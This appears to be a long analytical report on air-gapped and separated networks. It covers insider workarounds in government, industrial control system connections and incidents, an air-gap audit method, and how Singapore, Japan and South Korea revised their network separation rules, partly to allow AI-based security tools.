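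Two of the measures should have reduced the number of people with special access to systems or permission to move data on removable media. In *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden*, Schneier quotes the journalist Marcy Wheeler, who observed that the NSA didn't have solid records of how many such people there were. Without a starting count, the agency couldn't show how far the number had fallen. In 2018 the NSA's inspector general still found removable media that nobody had scanned for viruses and unfulfilled plans for two-person access, according to a news report copied to the Interesting People mailing list.

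These findings can't be generalized to all 40 measures, because the inspector general didn't pick the seven at random. Wheeler describes them as among the most important. Still, Pho went on taking files home until March 2015, well over a year after Snowden's leak, so whichever controls were in place by then didn't stop him for many months. An employer that counts announced controls as protection will overestimate its security. It may also underestimate how much work the controls create, since a two-person rule adds little work until someone has to find a second person.

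### Why known cases can't give a rate

Workarounds become known partly by luck. The CIA found Deutch's files because he asked to keep his government computers after leaving, and a security officer went to his house to make an inventory. The oldest classified document recovered dated from June 1995, 18 months before the visit. If Deutch had bought his own computer, as his staff urged him to, the agency might never have looked. The Signal messages became public because the national security adviser had invited the editor of *The Atlantic* to the group.

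The number of known cases is the true number multiplied by the chance that a case becomes public. Three known cases imply about 30 in total if that chance is 10%, and about 3,000 if it is 0.1%. Nobody knows the chance, so nobody can estimate the total this way. The CIA had discovered the other senior official's files only a month before Deutch's, which suggests that the practice wasn't extremely rare among its leaders. But calculating a rate would also require knowing how many officials' computers the agency had checked.

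Harmful cases are more likely to become public, which makes workarounds look more dangerous than they usually are. Suppose 1,000 people take work home and a thief robs one of them. If the theft is certain to become public and each of the other cases has a 1% chance, the public will hear of about 11 cases. The apparent rate of theft will be one in 11, but the true rate is one in 1,000. The rare loss may still be large enough to justify a strict rule, but the cost-benefit calculation should use the true rate.

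An employer can learn more from random checks. If it inspects 300 randomly chosen unclassified laptops and finds no classified files, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such laptops have any. In general, if n random checks find none, the 95% upper limit on the share of laptops with classified files is roughly 3 ÷ n. Laptop inspections can't detect what people do on their own phones.

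In its *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025), the DoD Office of Inspector General asked the Pentagon's intelligence and security office to find out how widely staff across the department used unapproved messaging. The intelligence and security office offered a smaller risk assessment and two questions in a future survey, which the inspector general rejected as inadequate. The survey questions would probably undercount use, since they ask people to admit to breaking a rule. Twenty-two of the 48 recommendations in seven earlier reports were still open.

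Convenience is also the best excuse for someone who gets caught. A spy with secret files at home would give much the same explanation as Pho, that he was catching up on work. Investigators can test this claim by checking whether the person had turned down an approved alternative, whether the files related to current tasks, and whether he hid the practice from colleagues. Deutch does badly on the first test because he had a classified computer in his office and avoided it for his most sensitive documents. Pho's explanation is more believable because he had no approved way to work at home, although his conduct was no safer for it.

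### What the cases jointly support

The cases show that people with long training, high clearances and a great deal to lose do evade isolation controls, some of them to get legitimate work done. This extends the findings from offices and hospitals to classified work, but it doesn't show how common such evasion is. The cases also suggest that an approved route is necessary to prevent workarounds but not always sufficient. The staff in Romania had no approved route and might well have used one, but Deutch and Hegseth each used something else even though they had one.

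Better tools won't stop senior people from working around the controls. Colleagues watched Deutch write a secret memo on the wrong computer, and Hegseth's staff ran a cable to his phone. Subordinates find it hard to refuse their leaders, and those leaders' appointees may end up managing the investigation. The official who checks a director's computers should therefore report to someone the director can't dismiss.

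Penalties seem a weak guide to the harm done. Pho went to prison, while Deutch lost his clearances and the other CIA official was demoted a grade, though their conduct risked similar losses. Pho's case was worse in that hackers reportedly stole what he took, but none of the three chose whether that would happen. Staff who notice such differences may conclude that punishment depends on rank or luck, which makes it less of a deterrent.

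## Checking whether an air gap is real

An air gap can also disappear without anyone breaking a rule. A site approves a connection for a good reason, nobody removes it afterwards, and the official network diagram still shows a gap. Industrial plants provide the best evidence of this, because assessors have examined many of them and engineers have argued for years about the results. A plant usually has a business network for email and orders, and a control network for its operational technology (OT), the computers that run pumps, turbines and other machinery. Any air gap should lie between the two networks.

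### Why plants need outside contact

Even a plant that rarely changes its software has to bring some in. The controls engineer Eric Byres (2011), in *#1 ICS and SCADA Security Myth*, gives ordinary examples: a consultant sends new control logic to fix a fault that keeps stopping production, Adobe releases a critical patch for the program staff use to read manuals, and the laboratory sends a better recipe for the product. If the plant's network is disconnected, an engineer carries the files in on a USB drive or a laptop, along with any malicious software that came with them. Criminals have exploited the need for updates by disguising ransomware as one from Rockwell Automation, a maker of industrial controllers, according to SecurityWeek's *Air Gap or Not, Why ICS/SCADA Networks Are at Risk*.

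Muncaster (2026) reports in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* that 58% of respondents to a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training company, said they would have to shut down or be unable to operate within a year if their main automation vendor disappeared. Because plants depend on their vendors, they open remote connections for the vendors' technicians, and a temporary connection becomes a permanent path into the network if nobody closes it.

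Production data also has to leave the plant, since managers want to compare output with orders. If the link for that data carries traffic both ways, an intruder in the office network may be able to reach the machinery. ISAGCA's *Common ICS Cybersecurity Myth #1*, a post by a Siemens manager on the industry alliance's blog, cites the 2015 attack on Ukrainian utilities. The attackers got into other networks first, then moved to the controls and cut power to more than 225,000 customers.

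An engineer's laptop can connect two networks that share no cable. If she plugs it into the office network in the morning and into a controller in the afternoon, it can carry a malicious program from one to the other. Phones can do the same when staff charge them from a control computer.

### McGurk's eleven connections

Sean McGurk, who ran the US Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity operations centre, told a US House subcommittee on 25 May 2011 that his department had never found a control network separated from the business network in hundreds of vulnerability assessments at private companies. He said there were 11 direct connections between the two networks on average, and up to 250 in extreme cases.

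McGurk gave these figures in answer to a question, without a dataset, a list of sites or a definition of a connection. A connection could be a cable, a permitted route through a firewall or a pair of computers that exchange data, so the same plant might have three by one count and 30 by another. Few plants may have been close to the average, too. If one of 100 assessed plants had 250 connections, the other 99 would have averaged fewer than nine. A link to the business network also isn't necessarily a link to the internet, and a firewall may protect it well.

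His statement that no plant had separate networks is more informative, because it depends less on how the assessors counted. If 200 random checks found no separated network, the true share of plants with one would probably be below about 1.5%. But these plants were not a random sample, and operators who were confident of their isolation may have been less likely to have an assessment. Writers on industrial security, including Byres and ISAGCA, still quote the figures, but they all rely on the same half-minute of testimony from 2011.

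### The argument that air gaps are a myth

Byres used McGurk's figures to argue that plants should stop relying on air gaps. He noted that the big equipment makers' engineering manuals didn't recommend them, and that Siemens had removed the advice from its security notices. In his view, disconnecting the network leads people to use USB drives and laptops, which are harder to manage and just as easy to infect. The worst result is complacency, since a manager who believes the plant is isolated has little reason to watch for intruders. Byres made exceptions for trivial devices such as his home thermostat and perhaps for nuclear reactor controls. His company sold industrial firewalls, so he had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but his examples are easy to check at any plant.

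Part of the dispute is about what "air gap" means. Byres counts a USB drive as a connection, while the US government definition allows people to carry data across by hand. Under the government definition, a plant that gets its updates on USB drives still has an air gap, unlike one with 11 cables to the office. The difference also matters for security, because an attacker can use a cable to look around and keep sending instructions, while a malicious program on a USB drive usually has to work without further help.

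### Slammer and Stuxnet

The Slammer worm, a program that copied itself between database servers, reached the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio on 25 January 2003. The company's firewall would have blocked it, but the worm came in on a consultant's data line that joined the corporate network behind the firewall, according to the US nuclear regulator (NRC, 2003). It then spread to the plant's network and flooded it with traffic. Operators lost a display of safety readings for 4 hours 50 minutes and the plant process computer for 6 hours 9 minutes.

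Eleven months earlier, the regulator had warned operators about connections that bypass their defences. The company's IT staff had dealt with the warning without telling the plant's computer engineers. Those engineers also hadn't heard of Microsoft's patch for the flaw, released more than six months before the worm arrived. The reactor was already shut down for repairs, according to CBS News, and the worm didn't affect the plant's control and protection functions.

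Davis-Besse had a firewall that could be bypassed, not an air gap. Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz was much better isolated, but Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, got in on USB drives and sabotaged its centrifuges. Public accounts differ on who carried it in. Stuxnet's makers had to write a program that could recognise the right controllers and damage the machinery without further instructions, which takes far more skill and preparation than finding an unprotected line.

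### Connections in 2025 and 2026

Newer surveys cover attacks and defences, whereas McGurk counted connections. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports a SANS Institute survey of 330 industrial security professionals. About 22% had an incident in the past year, and half of those incidents involved unauthorised access from outside. Because that share is based on about 73 respondents, sampling error alone would allow anything from 38% to 62%. Nearly a third of all respondents had no central inventory of the points where people could log in remotely. At most 13% had fully adopted stricter measures, such as recording remote sessions or approving each one as it starts.

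The SANS Institute attributes much of this exposure to changes companies made during the pandemic, when more staff needed remote access. OPSWAT (2025), a security vendor that sponsored the survey, says the intruders often got in through connections for outside maintenance firms.

In the 2026 survey, the share of respondents who reported an incident rose to 34%. Some of the increase may come from a change in who answered, since the sample doubled to 696. One of the two most common types of incident, at 31%, involved stolen logins that worked on both business and control networks. Such logins can let an intruder through a firewall that would otherwise block them.

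Managers seem more confident than the evidence justifies. In *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, Zorz (2026) reports that every security leader who answered expected their plant to keep running if attackers took over the whole business network. Only 14% of them reported routine technical tests, such as attacks simulated by specialists. Among practitioners, 40% didn't know whether their plant could run safely by hand for more than two days. The group of leaders was smaller than the main sample, so these percentages are rough.

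Security vendors also publish figures, but they sell products to fix the problems they report. Claroty's *New Research Finds 58% of Cyber-Physical System Operators* (2026) gives a much higher rate of attacks than the SANS survey, but Claroty asked business and technology leaders a different question. The vendor Forescout analysed 47,700 network segments, which are groups of devices that can communicate freely. Only 13% of the segments with OT devices contained nothing else, according to *Network Segmentation Failures Expand the Corporate Attack Surface* (Muncaster, 2026). This shows that companies mix different kinds of equipment, but a mixed segment may have no outside connection, so it does not show that 87% of air gaps had failed.

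A commonly cited 2011 figure on removable media comes from a study, described by SecurityWeek, in which Homeland Security staff dropped disks and USB drives in the car parks of federal agencies and contractors. People put 60% of them into work computers. That figure shouldn't be used as a current rate for plants, because the people who picked them up weren't necessarily plant operators and many employers, including the Pentagon, have since restricted USB drives.

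Some programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that operate machinery, have no separation from the internet. In April 2026 the FBI and five other US agencies warned of attacks on such controllers in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*. From at least March, the attackers connected directly to exposed controllers with the manufacturer's engineering software, according to CyberInsider's *US warns of Iranian hackers targeting PLCs across critical sectors*. Crowell & Moring's *Federal Agencies Warn of Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploiting Internet-Facing Operational Technology Devices* (2026) reports that several organisations suffered disruption and financial losses. Forescout describes attacks on refrigeration controls in France that caused physical damage without malicious software.

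### What imperfect separation still stops

These attacks are also the best evidence for keeping plants separate, even imperfectly. The Iranian-affiliated group connected directly to controllers over the internet, so it didn't have to get past a business network or persuade anyone to plug in a drive. It could not have done this if the controllers had been unreachable from the internet. *Air-gapped systems*, an article by the industrial risk adviser DNV, similarly notes that automated attacks that search the whole internet for a particular flaw don't find isolated systems.

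Paul Ferguson, a security researcher whom Byres had quoted as a supporter of air gaps, replied in the comments on Byres's article. He accepted that an air gap isn't completely secure and that many companies can't or won't maintain one. But he wrote that it "sure does remove a vast amount of the threat," and that it was disingenuous to say an air gap couldn't be achieved. Another commenter thought Byres was attacking a position that no security specialist holds, since an air gap is normally one defence among several.

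Davis-Besse also supports the reply. OODA Loop (2003) quotes the regulator as saying its rules require safety-related systems to be isolated or able only to send data out. The worm disabled monitoring computers that were not isolated in this way, but it did not affect the protection functions. Stricter isolation for the most important equipment seems to have worked, even though the rest of the network was badly exposed.

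A simple calculation shows why it's worth removing some connections even if a few have to stay. Suppose each connection independently gives attackers a 2% chance of getting through in a year. With n connections, the chance that at least one lets them in is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each connection had an independent 2% chance of being breached, the chance of at least one breach would be 6% with three connections, 20% with 11, and over 99% with 250. The 2% is invented, and the risks would not be independent if one password worked on every connection. In that case, removing eight of the 11 connections would help much less than changing the password.

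The reply is least convincing for insiders and for attackers who go through the business network, as they did in Ukraine. Taking a plant off the internet stops casual attackers even if its link to the office is poorly guarded, but it does much less to stop an intelligence service.

### Patches that arrive late

Isolation also makes a system slower to repair. DNV warns that air-gapped systems receive patches and new virus signatures late. Staff may be lax about passwords and monitoring inside the gap because they trust everything there. When something goes wrong, specialists have to come to the site instead of logging in. DNV gives no measurements, so a planner has to estimate the delay.

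Suppose a connected plant installs patches an average of 10 days after release because it tests them first. An isolated plant that does the same tests but carries patches in once a quarter waits about 45 days longer on average, for a total of 55. Each flaw then stays open 5.5 times as long. If attacks arrive at a steady rate, isolation has to stop at least 82% of them to compensate for the delay. If it stops 95%, the number that reach an unpatched machine falls by almost three-quarters. Attacks may increase after a patch comes out, because attackers can learn about the flaw from it, so the first few weeks matter most. An isolated site can save most of the 45 days by making a special trip for urgent patches.

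Some machines can't take patches at all. McGurk told Congress that many control systems were 10, 20 or 30 years old and couldn't run new security software. He thought operators should put such equipment in a secure enclave or otherwise reduce the risk of running it. The argument for isolation is strongest for these machines, because isolating them doesn't delay any patches. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, the patch was missing because nobody had told the people who would have installed it, not because of isolation.

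### How to audit an air gap

An auditor should expect to find connections and try to identify all of them. No single method is enough, as the table shows for some common paths.

| Path | Best way to find it | Why a traffic recording can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent link to the business network | Traffic capture | It rarely does |
| Vendor's line, switched on only for repairs | Inventory and interviews | No repair takes place during the recording |
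| Mobile-phone modem in a cabinet | Physical inspection | The traffic bypasses the recorder |
| USB drives | Interviews and computer logs | They create no network traffic |
| Laptop used on both networks | Interviews and computer logs | It looks like an approved device |

The audit starts with an inventory of every device on the protected network and every connection to anything outside it. Each connection needs an owner, a purpose and an end date. The auditor should state what she counts as one connection, so that next year's count is comparable. She should also collect maintenance contracts and bills for phone and data lines, since a company may still be paying for a line that its engineers have forgotten. The first correction the NRC listed at Davis-Besse was documenting all external connections. The inventory will take longer than most managers expect. *Even with OT network visibility,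 critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey in which 68% of leaders in critical infrastructure couldn't see every connected asset.

The next step is *traffic capture*, in which the auditor copies the traffic at the boundary and at several points inside, then compares it with the inventory. Any outside address that isn't on the list needs an explanation. She should listen passively at first, because old controllers may fail when a scanner sends them unexpected messages. The recording should cover a full cycle of work, including a vendor's visit and the end-of-month reports. If someone uses a link on one day in each 90-day quarter, a two-week recording has only about a 16% chance of catching it. A computer that repeatedly fails to contact an update server is also worth investigating, since it may succeed as soon as somebody plugs in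 a cable.

During the *physical inspection*, the auditor follows cables from each cabinet and looks for modems, wireless equipment and devices that don't belong, which may include game consoles. Pogorelec (2026), in *Game consoles and Teslas are slipping past OT network segmentation*, reports that the vendor Claroty counted 963 consoles at industrial sites, 89.5% of them on production networks. Claroty also found thousands of cars on company Wi-Fi across all the kinds of site it studied, apparently because employees connect them for software updates. A wireless survey should therefore include the car park. Power grids and railways also have equipment at remote sites, where an intruder could attach a device, as DNV points out. The auditor can't visit all of these sites, but she should choose a random sample so that nobody knows in advance which cabinets she will inspect.

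*Interviews* should concentrate on how updates arrive. The auditor should ask an engineer to show how the latest update got onto a particular machine, then ask the night shift and the vendor's technician the same thing. Asking "Do you follow the USB policy?" is less useful because most people will say yes. She should promise not to report individuals for ordinary shortcuts, because people who have worked around a slow procedure won't otherwise describe what they did. She should also interview IT staff and plant engineers separately and compare their answers, because at Davis-Besse the IT staff hadn't told the engineers what they had done about the regulator's warning.

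She can check the answers against the machines. Many computers record which USB drives people have plugged in. If a program on an isolated computer is newer than the last approved transfer, somebody brought it in another way. This comparison takes little effort and doesn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty.

After the site has closed the unnecessary connections, the auditor retests by repeating the capture and inspection, then asking specialists to try to get from the business network to the control network. The site should replace any connection that people still need before closing it, or the traffic will probably move to a USB drive. The site also has to retest regularly. If six unapproved connections appear each year and each audit finds and closes all of them, a site with annual audits will have three open on average, and one with quarterly audits will have 0.75. A site should also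 retest after a merger, a new maintenance contract or an emergency in which people opened connections in a hurry.

### How research differs from a plant

Control systems often last for decades, and the same controllers send the same kinds of message to the same computers every day, so an unfamiliar program or address stands out. Research networks change constantly. A plant might bring in 12 software updates a year, while a laboratory with 50 researchers who each need two new packages a week would bring in about 4,400 over 44 working weeks. An engineer can examine 12 updates individually, but the laboratory needs automatic checks. Its auditor should compare what each machine runs with the record of approved imports, because a fixed list of normal software would soon be out of date.

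Patching should be easier in a laboratory, because restarting a research computer may interrupt an experiment but won't stop a production line or cut off anyone's electricity. A research site therefore has less excuse for leaving patches until the next quarter.

Plants and laboratories also often need to block data in opposite directions. A plant mainly has to keep harmful commands out and can safely publish most of its production readings, so a link that only sends data out suits it, as it did the safety systems at nuclear plants. A laboratory with secrets mainly has to stop them from leaving, so Livermore's link only carries data in. But researchers also have to get their results out, and a stolen secret can leave by the same route. An auditor should therefore spend much of her time on incoming USB drives at a plant, and more of it on outgoing files at a laboratory.

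## Revising a separation rule in service: Singapore, Japan and South Korea

Singapore, Japan and South Korea each cut large numbers of office workers off from the internet and later loosened the restriction. Office workers resemble researchers more than factory controllers do, because they need outside information every day. These policies are therefore the closest thing to a national trial of isolation, but their effects are hard to separate from those of other security measures the governments introduced at the same time. The official accounts also describe the burden on staff without measuring it.

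### Singapore's civil servants

In June 2016 Singapore said it would disconnect about 100,000 public servants' computers from the internet within a year. Global Voices' *Singapore Plans to Pull the Plug on Internet Access for Public Servants* (2016) reports that staff could still go online at shared terminals in their offices or on their own devices, and that schools were exempt. Some civil servants got a second laptop for browsing, according to *Secure Internet Surfing*, a page by GovTech, the government's technology agency.

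A government spokesperson told Marketing-Interactive that no recent breach had prompted the decision (*Internet access to be cut from public servants' computers*). But *Singapore Unplugs*, a blog post by the security vendor Tenable, quotes the head of the national cybersecurity agency as saying that more than 16 attacks had got past the government's outer defences in the previous year. He expected separation to stop attackers from planting malware over the internet and sending stolen data out. Without a matching count for later years, people outside the government cannot tell whether it did.

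Press reports disagreed about which emails staff could forward to private accounts. Out-Law notes that one newspaper said they could forward work emails, while the BBC quoted an official who said they could forward only non-work emails. If the newspaper was right, the rules allowed a civil servant who wanted to open a link to send government email to a phone that the government didn't manage.

The government allowed a year for the change and promised workshops where staff could help find alternatives, according to Digital News Asia (*Singapore's Internet cutoff*). If 100,000 staff each lost ten minutes a day (an invented figure) to changing devices, the government would lose the work of about 2,100 full-time employees. Rice Media's *What is Life at Work Without the Internet?* suggests that staff without internet on their computers might waste less time on social media, but they still had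 their phones.

### Hospitals that were exempt until a breach

Singapore's public hospitals and clinics stayed connected to the internet. In July 2018 the government announced that attackers had stolen patient data from SingHealth, the largest public healthcare group. Deputy Prime Minister Teo Chee Hean said that thousands of connected computers had given the attackers a way in, and that the government "could and should have" separated healthcare from the internet too, according to The Online Citizen's *SingHealth fiasco* (2018).

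The exemption had looked reasonable at the time. Health officials had been studying ways to get similar protection with less effect on patients, and The Online Citizen reports that neither Hong Kong's Hospital Authority nor the US provider Kaiser Permanente had adopted full separation.

The response to the attack gives the best evidence from Singapore that separation works. From 10 July, specialists blocked the attackers' known connections, reinstalled servers from clean copies and disabled the tool the attackers had used to get in. They still saw malicious activity on 19 July, so they cut off web browsing at SingHealth, as the health ministry explains in *Cyberattack on SingHealth's IT System*. The official inquiry, quoted by the law blog barnoldlaw (2019), found no suspicious activity after 20 July, when the separation took effect. The other two public healthcare groups had also cut off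 web browsing by 23 July.

Separation probably helped, since the earlier measures hadn't been enough by themselves. But those measures were still in force after 20 July, and the government announced the attack that day, which may have led the intruders to give up.

Separation soon disrupted clinics. Healthcare IT News (*Singapore's Minister for Health outlines key responses to COI report's recommendations*) lists problems with emergency care, advice on prescriptions, patient education and appointment bookings, as well as administrative delays. Research and teaching suffered too. The health minister considered the arrangement workable but wanted something more efficient for the long term. He didn't say how many minutes a consultation lost or whether any patient came to harm, so these problems can't be weighed against the value of the protection.

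The ministry's preferred alternative was a *virtual browser*, which opens each web page on a separate server and sends the user only a picture of it. OpenGov Asia (2024) reports that the ministry had been testing one before the attack. Healthcare computers can still reach the internet only through the virtual browser and certain wireless zones. Other public servants can now browse on their work devices through GovTech's service, which filters out malware and cleans downloaded files.

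### Japan's three networks

Japan acted after a leak of personal data from its pension service in May 2015. That December the internal affairs minister asked every local government to divide its network into three parts:

- systems that use residents' national identity numbers, such as tax and welfare records
- internal systems, such as payroll and document management, connected to a closed government network
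- computers for email and the web

Files from the internet had to be cleaned before they entered the internal network. Local governments in each prefecture also began to share a single monitored internet gateway. The national government offered a subsidy, and all local governments had made the change by July 2017, according to the Cabinet Office summary *「三層の対策」によるセキュリティ対策の強化について*.

Japan's internal affairs ministry reviewed the policy in May 2020. Its report, *自治体情報セキュリティ対策の見直しについて*, credits the measures with a large fall in security incidents and says that malware infections have dropped sharply since the shared gateways opened in the 2017 financial year, but gives no numbers for either. The gateways opened at about the same time as local governments finished dividing their networks, so even exact counts wouldn't show which change caused the drop in infections.

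Separation also couldn't protect data on disks that had left the building. In December 2019 it emerged that someone had stolen hard disks that Kanagawa Prefecture had returned at the end of a lease with residents' information still on them.

Staff complained that the divided networks slowed them down, for example when they moved data into the identity-number systems or opened email attachments (総務省, *自治体情報セキュリティ対策の見直しのポイント*, 2020). Local governments also wanted wireless networks, remote work and cloud services. Some had already moved their ordinary work computers to the internet side or were considering it.

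The review kept separation for the identity-number systems, except for approved services such as online tax filing. For other work it offered a choice of models, and the ministry added another in 2024.

| Model | Where staff do most of their work | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | Internal network | The original design, with improvements |
| Alpha-prime (2024) | Internal network | Direct connections to named cloud services, such as video meetings |
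| Beta | Internet side | Work computers move |
| Beta-prime | Internet side | Work computers and important systems, such as accounting, move |

A local government that chose the beta model had to control access to each information asset, monitor its systems, have an emergency response team and train its staff. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) found that only 65% of municipalities had a response team, and half hadn't made clear what the team should do. At least 35% would have had to set one up to meet the conditions. For a small town with no security specialist, the stricter network may still have cost less.

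Using outside services also carries risks that the old design had limited. In December 2019 a fault at one cloud supplier disrupted 453 systems at 53 public bodies, and some of those bodies couldn't issue certificates or process care assessments for long periods. The ministry responded with advice on choosing suppliers and writing contracts, and continued to support cloud services.

### South Korea's banks

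A cyberattack on 20 March 2013 knocked out computer services at several South Korean banks. Financial firms have had to keep their internal networks off the internet since September 2013, according to The Korea Times' *Financial firms to be allowed to use generative AI, cloud computing* (2024). The rule may well have stopped attacks. In *금융사도 생성형 AI를 활용할 수 있도록, 망분리 규제가 완화될 예정입니다* (2024), the law firm Shin & Kim (법무법인 세종) credits it with protecting the financial system but doesn't give incident counts from before and after the rule.

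Developers had trouble building new products under the rule. The Financial Services Commission concedes in *FSC Introduces Roadmap to Make Improvements to Network Separation in Financial Industry* (2024) that separation was inefficient and obstructed research and development. Firms could use cloud software only for certain back-office tasks, such as managing documents and personnel, and couldn't use it to handle customers' credit information.

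The 2024 roadmap allowed firms to apply for exemptions to use generative AI, widened the permitted uses of cloud software and promised looser rules for development networks. In return, firms had to put other protections in place. In the longer term, the commission wanted firms to assess their own risks and have more freedom to choose their controls, but face strict penalties and compensation claims if their security failed.

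South Korea eased its rule faster in 2026 because of worries about Mythos, an Anthropic model that could help attackers find weaknesses in software. Banks wanted to use similar models to find the weaknesses first. The Financial Services Commission's *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector* (2026) describes one-year exemptions for security work only. To apply, a firm needed at least 10 trillion won in assets and 1,000 staff, and 49 firms met both conditions. Ten firms got exemptions in June. According to the Financial Supervisory Service's no-action letter (*비조치의견서*), they could connect only to services that held a recognised cloud-security certificate.

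In the first tests, AI models checked millions of lines of code within hours, and the results didn't depend on the security staff's skill, according to 도 (2026) in *금융권 AI 보안 문턱 낮춘다…망분리 완화 대상 75곳으로 확대*. The commission then lowered the size requirements, which made 59 financial firms eligible, and let 16 electronic financial service providers apply under separate criteria. It offered these 75 companies up to 15 more places. Smaller firms were still at a disadvantage because the selection favoured applicants with AI experience, according to 임 (2026) in *금융권 망분리 테스트 신청 문턱 낮췄지만 또 '대형사 우위'*.

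In early October, attackers who seem to have used AI agents hit 16 financial firms and exposed about 100,000 personal records. Two of the victims, Shinhan Bank and Hana Bank, had received exemptions in June. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) also reports that regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms they had reviewed.

| Bank | Exempt since June | Customers affected |
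|---|---|---|
| Shinhan | Yes | About 25,000 |
| Hana | Yes | 89 |
| Woori | Yes | None found, though attackers tried |
| KB Kookmin | No | 119 |

These numbers don't show that the exemptions caused the leaks. One exempt bank lost many records, but another lost fewer than a bank still under the full rule. Shinhan and Hana together account for only about a quarter of the exposed records. The exemptions also covered only connections to security tools, while investigators were looking at weaknesses in internal support systems (Lee, 2026, *CEOs of major banks grilled at Assembly audit over AI cyberattacks*).

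Both sides nonetheless used the attacks in their arguments. Supporters of separation said it had kept the intruders away from core financial data, and that banks should first secure neglected websites, such as those for loan agents. *AI는 AI로 맞선다더니… 무더기 해킹사고에 망분리 속도조절* (박 and 조, 2026) reports that opponents said banks needed outside AI to defend themselves against AI. The supporters' claim would be much stronger if investigators showed that intruders had reached a support system, tried to go further and been stopped at the boundary.

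The attacks led the commission to postpone its second round of exemptions the day before it was due to announce them, but it went ahead about a month later. It selected NongHyup Bank and the Industrial Bank of Korea but not KB Kookmin (서, 2026, *'망분리 예외' 국민은행 탈락...농협·기업은행 선정*). On 1 December the commission announced plans to exempt firms with strong security from the separation rule altogether (도, 2026, *금융권 AI 전환 속도 낸다⋯망분리·데이터 규제 손질*).

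### South Korea's government offices

The National Intelligence Service separately required government bodies to divide their networks. On 1 May 2026 it replaced that requirement in its guidelines with a grading system called N2SF. Each agency must now grade its information and systems as classified, sensitive or open, and choose protections to match. According to *대규모 국가·공공 정보화 사업에 N2SF 적용한다* (방, 2026), the framework has about 300 security controls and the government is spending 6 billion won on seven trials this year. In one, the interior ministry is testing safe access to generative AI from officials' work computers.

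Most agencies haven't got that far. In a security vendor's survey at a security conference in September 2026, 80% of public bodies were still reviewing the framework, and they found grading information and writing policies harder than installing the technology (박, 2026, *공공 80% "N2SF 검토 단계"…등급 분류에 고민*). The 80% is only a rough guide because the survey came from a vendor, but the intelligence service also found that large government IT projects weren't applying the framework.

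Agencies had also been grading similar data differently, so the intelligence service began writing a common guide, according to *국정원, N2SF 데이터 분류 가이드라인 연내 마련…공공 AI·클라우드 활성화 기대* (박, 2026). It planned to issue the guide by the end of 2026, months after deleting the old rule. An agency has no safe basis for connecting anything until it has graded its data, so many agencies probably still use their separated networks.

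Grading also gives officials a reason to be too cautious, because they may lose their jobs for marking a secret file as open but only inconvenience colleagues by marking a harmless one as sensitive. If Korean officials give too little weight to the drawbacks of secrecy, as the 1997 US commission found American officials did, much of the old separation will survive under the new system.

### Whether generative AI caused the changes

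Japan and Singapore both found that ordinary office work needed more internet access than their rules allowed. Japan's local governments wanted cloud services, remote work and easier access to attachments. The country's main revision came two and a half years before ChatGPT, so generative AI can't explain it. Singapore's health ministry was testing its virtual browser before the 2018 attack.

AI was part of the reason South Korea revised its separation rule for the financial sector. Two of the three main changes in the 2024 roadmap, on cloud software and development networks, addressed complaints that would have existed without AI. AI made those complaints more urgent, because most AI services ran on the internet and banks could see competitors using them. The commission created the emergency exemptions of 2026, however, specifically so that banks could use AI for defence, and it probably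 would not have done so that year without models like Mythos.

The intelligence service's new framework falls somewhere between the two. Treating public notices and state secrets alike was wasteful long before AI and cloud services, which are the usual reasons given for the framework.

### What each country kept

| | Singapore | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Civil service: general threat, no recent breach. Healthcare: SingHealth attack, 2018 | Pension leak, 2015 | Finance: attack on banks, 2013 |
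| Design | Work computers off the internet, with separate devices for browsing | Three networks and shared gateways | Internal networks off the internet |
| Exemptions | Schools; healthcare until 2018 | Approved services, such as online tax filing, from 2020 | Selected firms and uses |
| Effect on incidents | No suspicious activity at SingHealth after separation | "Large" fall, no figures | No before-and-after count |
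| Effect on work | Delays in clinics; research disrupted | Slow data imports and attachments | Obstacles to development and cloud software |
| Pressure to revise | Patient care and productivity | Cloud services, remote work and staff complaints | Development needs, cloud software, then AI |
| Replacement | Virtual browser and filtered browsing | A choice of models; strict separation for identity-number systems | Finance: exemptions, with full release planned for strong firms. Government: grading |

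The revisions seem to have narrowed the use of isolation rather than shown that it failed. Japan kept its strictest barrier around residents' identity-number data and relaxed the rules mainly for other work. Singapore's hospital computers still can't connect to the internet directly. The governments also built virtual browsers and monitored gateways, which suggests they still saw value in separation.

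The original rules had an important flaw, which was that they applied the same restriction to tasks with very different risks. A clerk opening an attachment about a meeting room had to follow a procedure designed to protect secrets. Such rules also use up people's willingness to comply on work that needs little protection, so fewer people may follow them when handling sensitive work.

South Korea's change for banks is the hardest case to describe as a narrowing of the rule. If the commission frees the strongest firms from the rule altogether, those firms will decide for themselves what to isolate. 이 (2026), in *망분리 완화 앞둔 금융권…제로트러스트 전환·보안 투자 과제*, reports that speakers at a financial security conference in November advised them to check users continuously even inside the network and to stop intruders from spreading to core systems. One consultant recommended planning the investment in stages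 over three to five years. An exempt bank will still have internal barriers if it follows this advice, but it could also connect everything and give up isolation.

Looser separation rules require more security expertise. Japan's beta model requires monitoring and a response team, and South Korea selects firms partly for their security expertise. A separated network takes less work to defend because it has fewer connections to watch, but every member of staff loses time to the separation. A large bank with its own specialists can probably protect itself with less isolation, while a town hall with one IT officer may be better off accepting the slow attachments.

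Japan could measure how much protection local governments lose by switching to the looser models. They use different models under the same national rules, so the ministry could compare incidents and processing times before and after each switch. Local governments with strong security teams are more likely to choose the beta model, so the comparison should match them with others that have similar teams but kept the alpha model. It should also count attempted attacks separately from successful ones, because a safer network with better monitoring can record more attacks.

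## Building approved routes for software, data and AI tools

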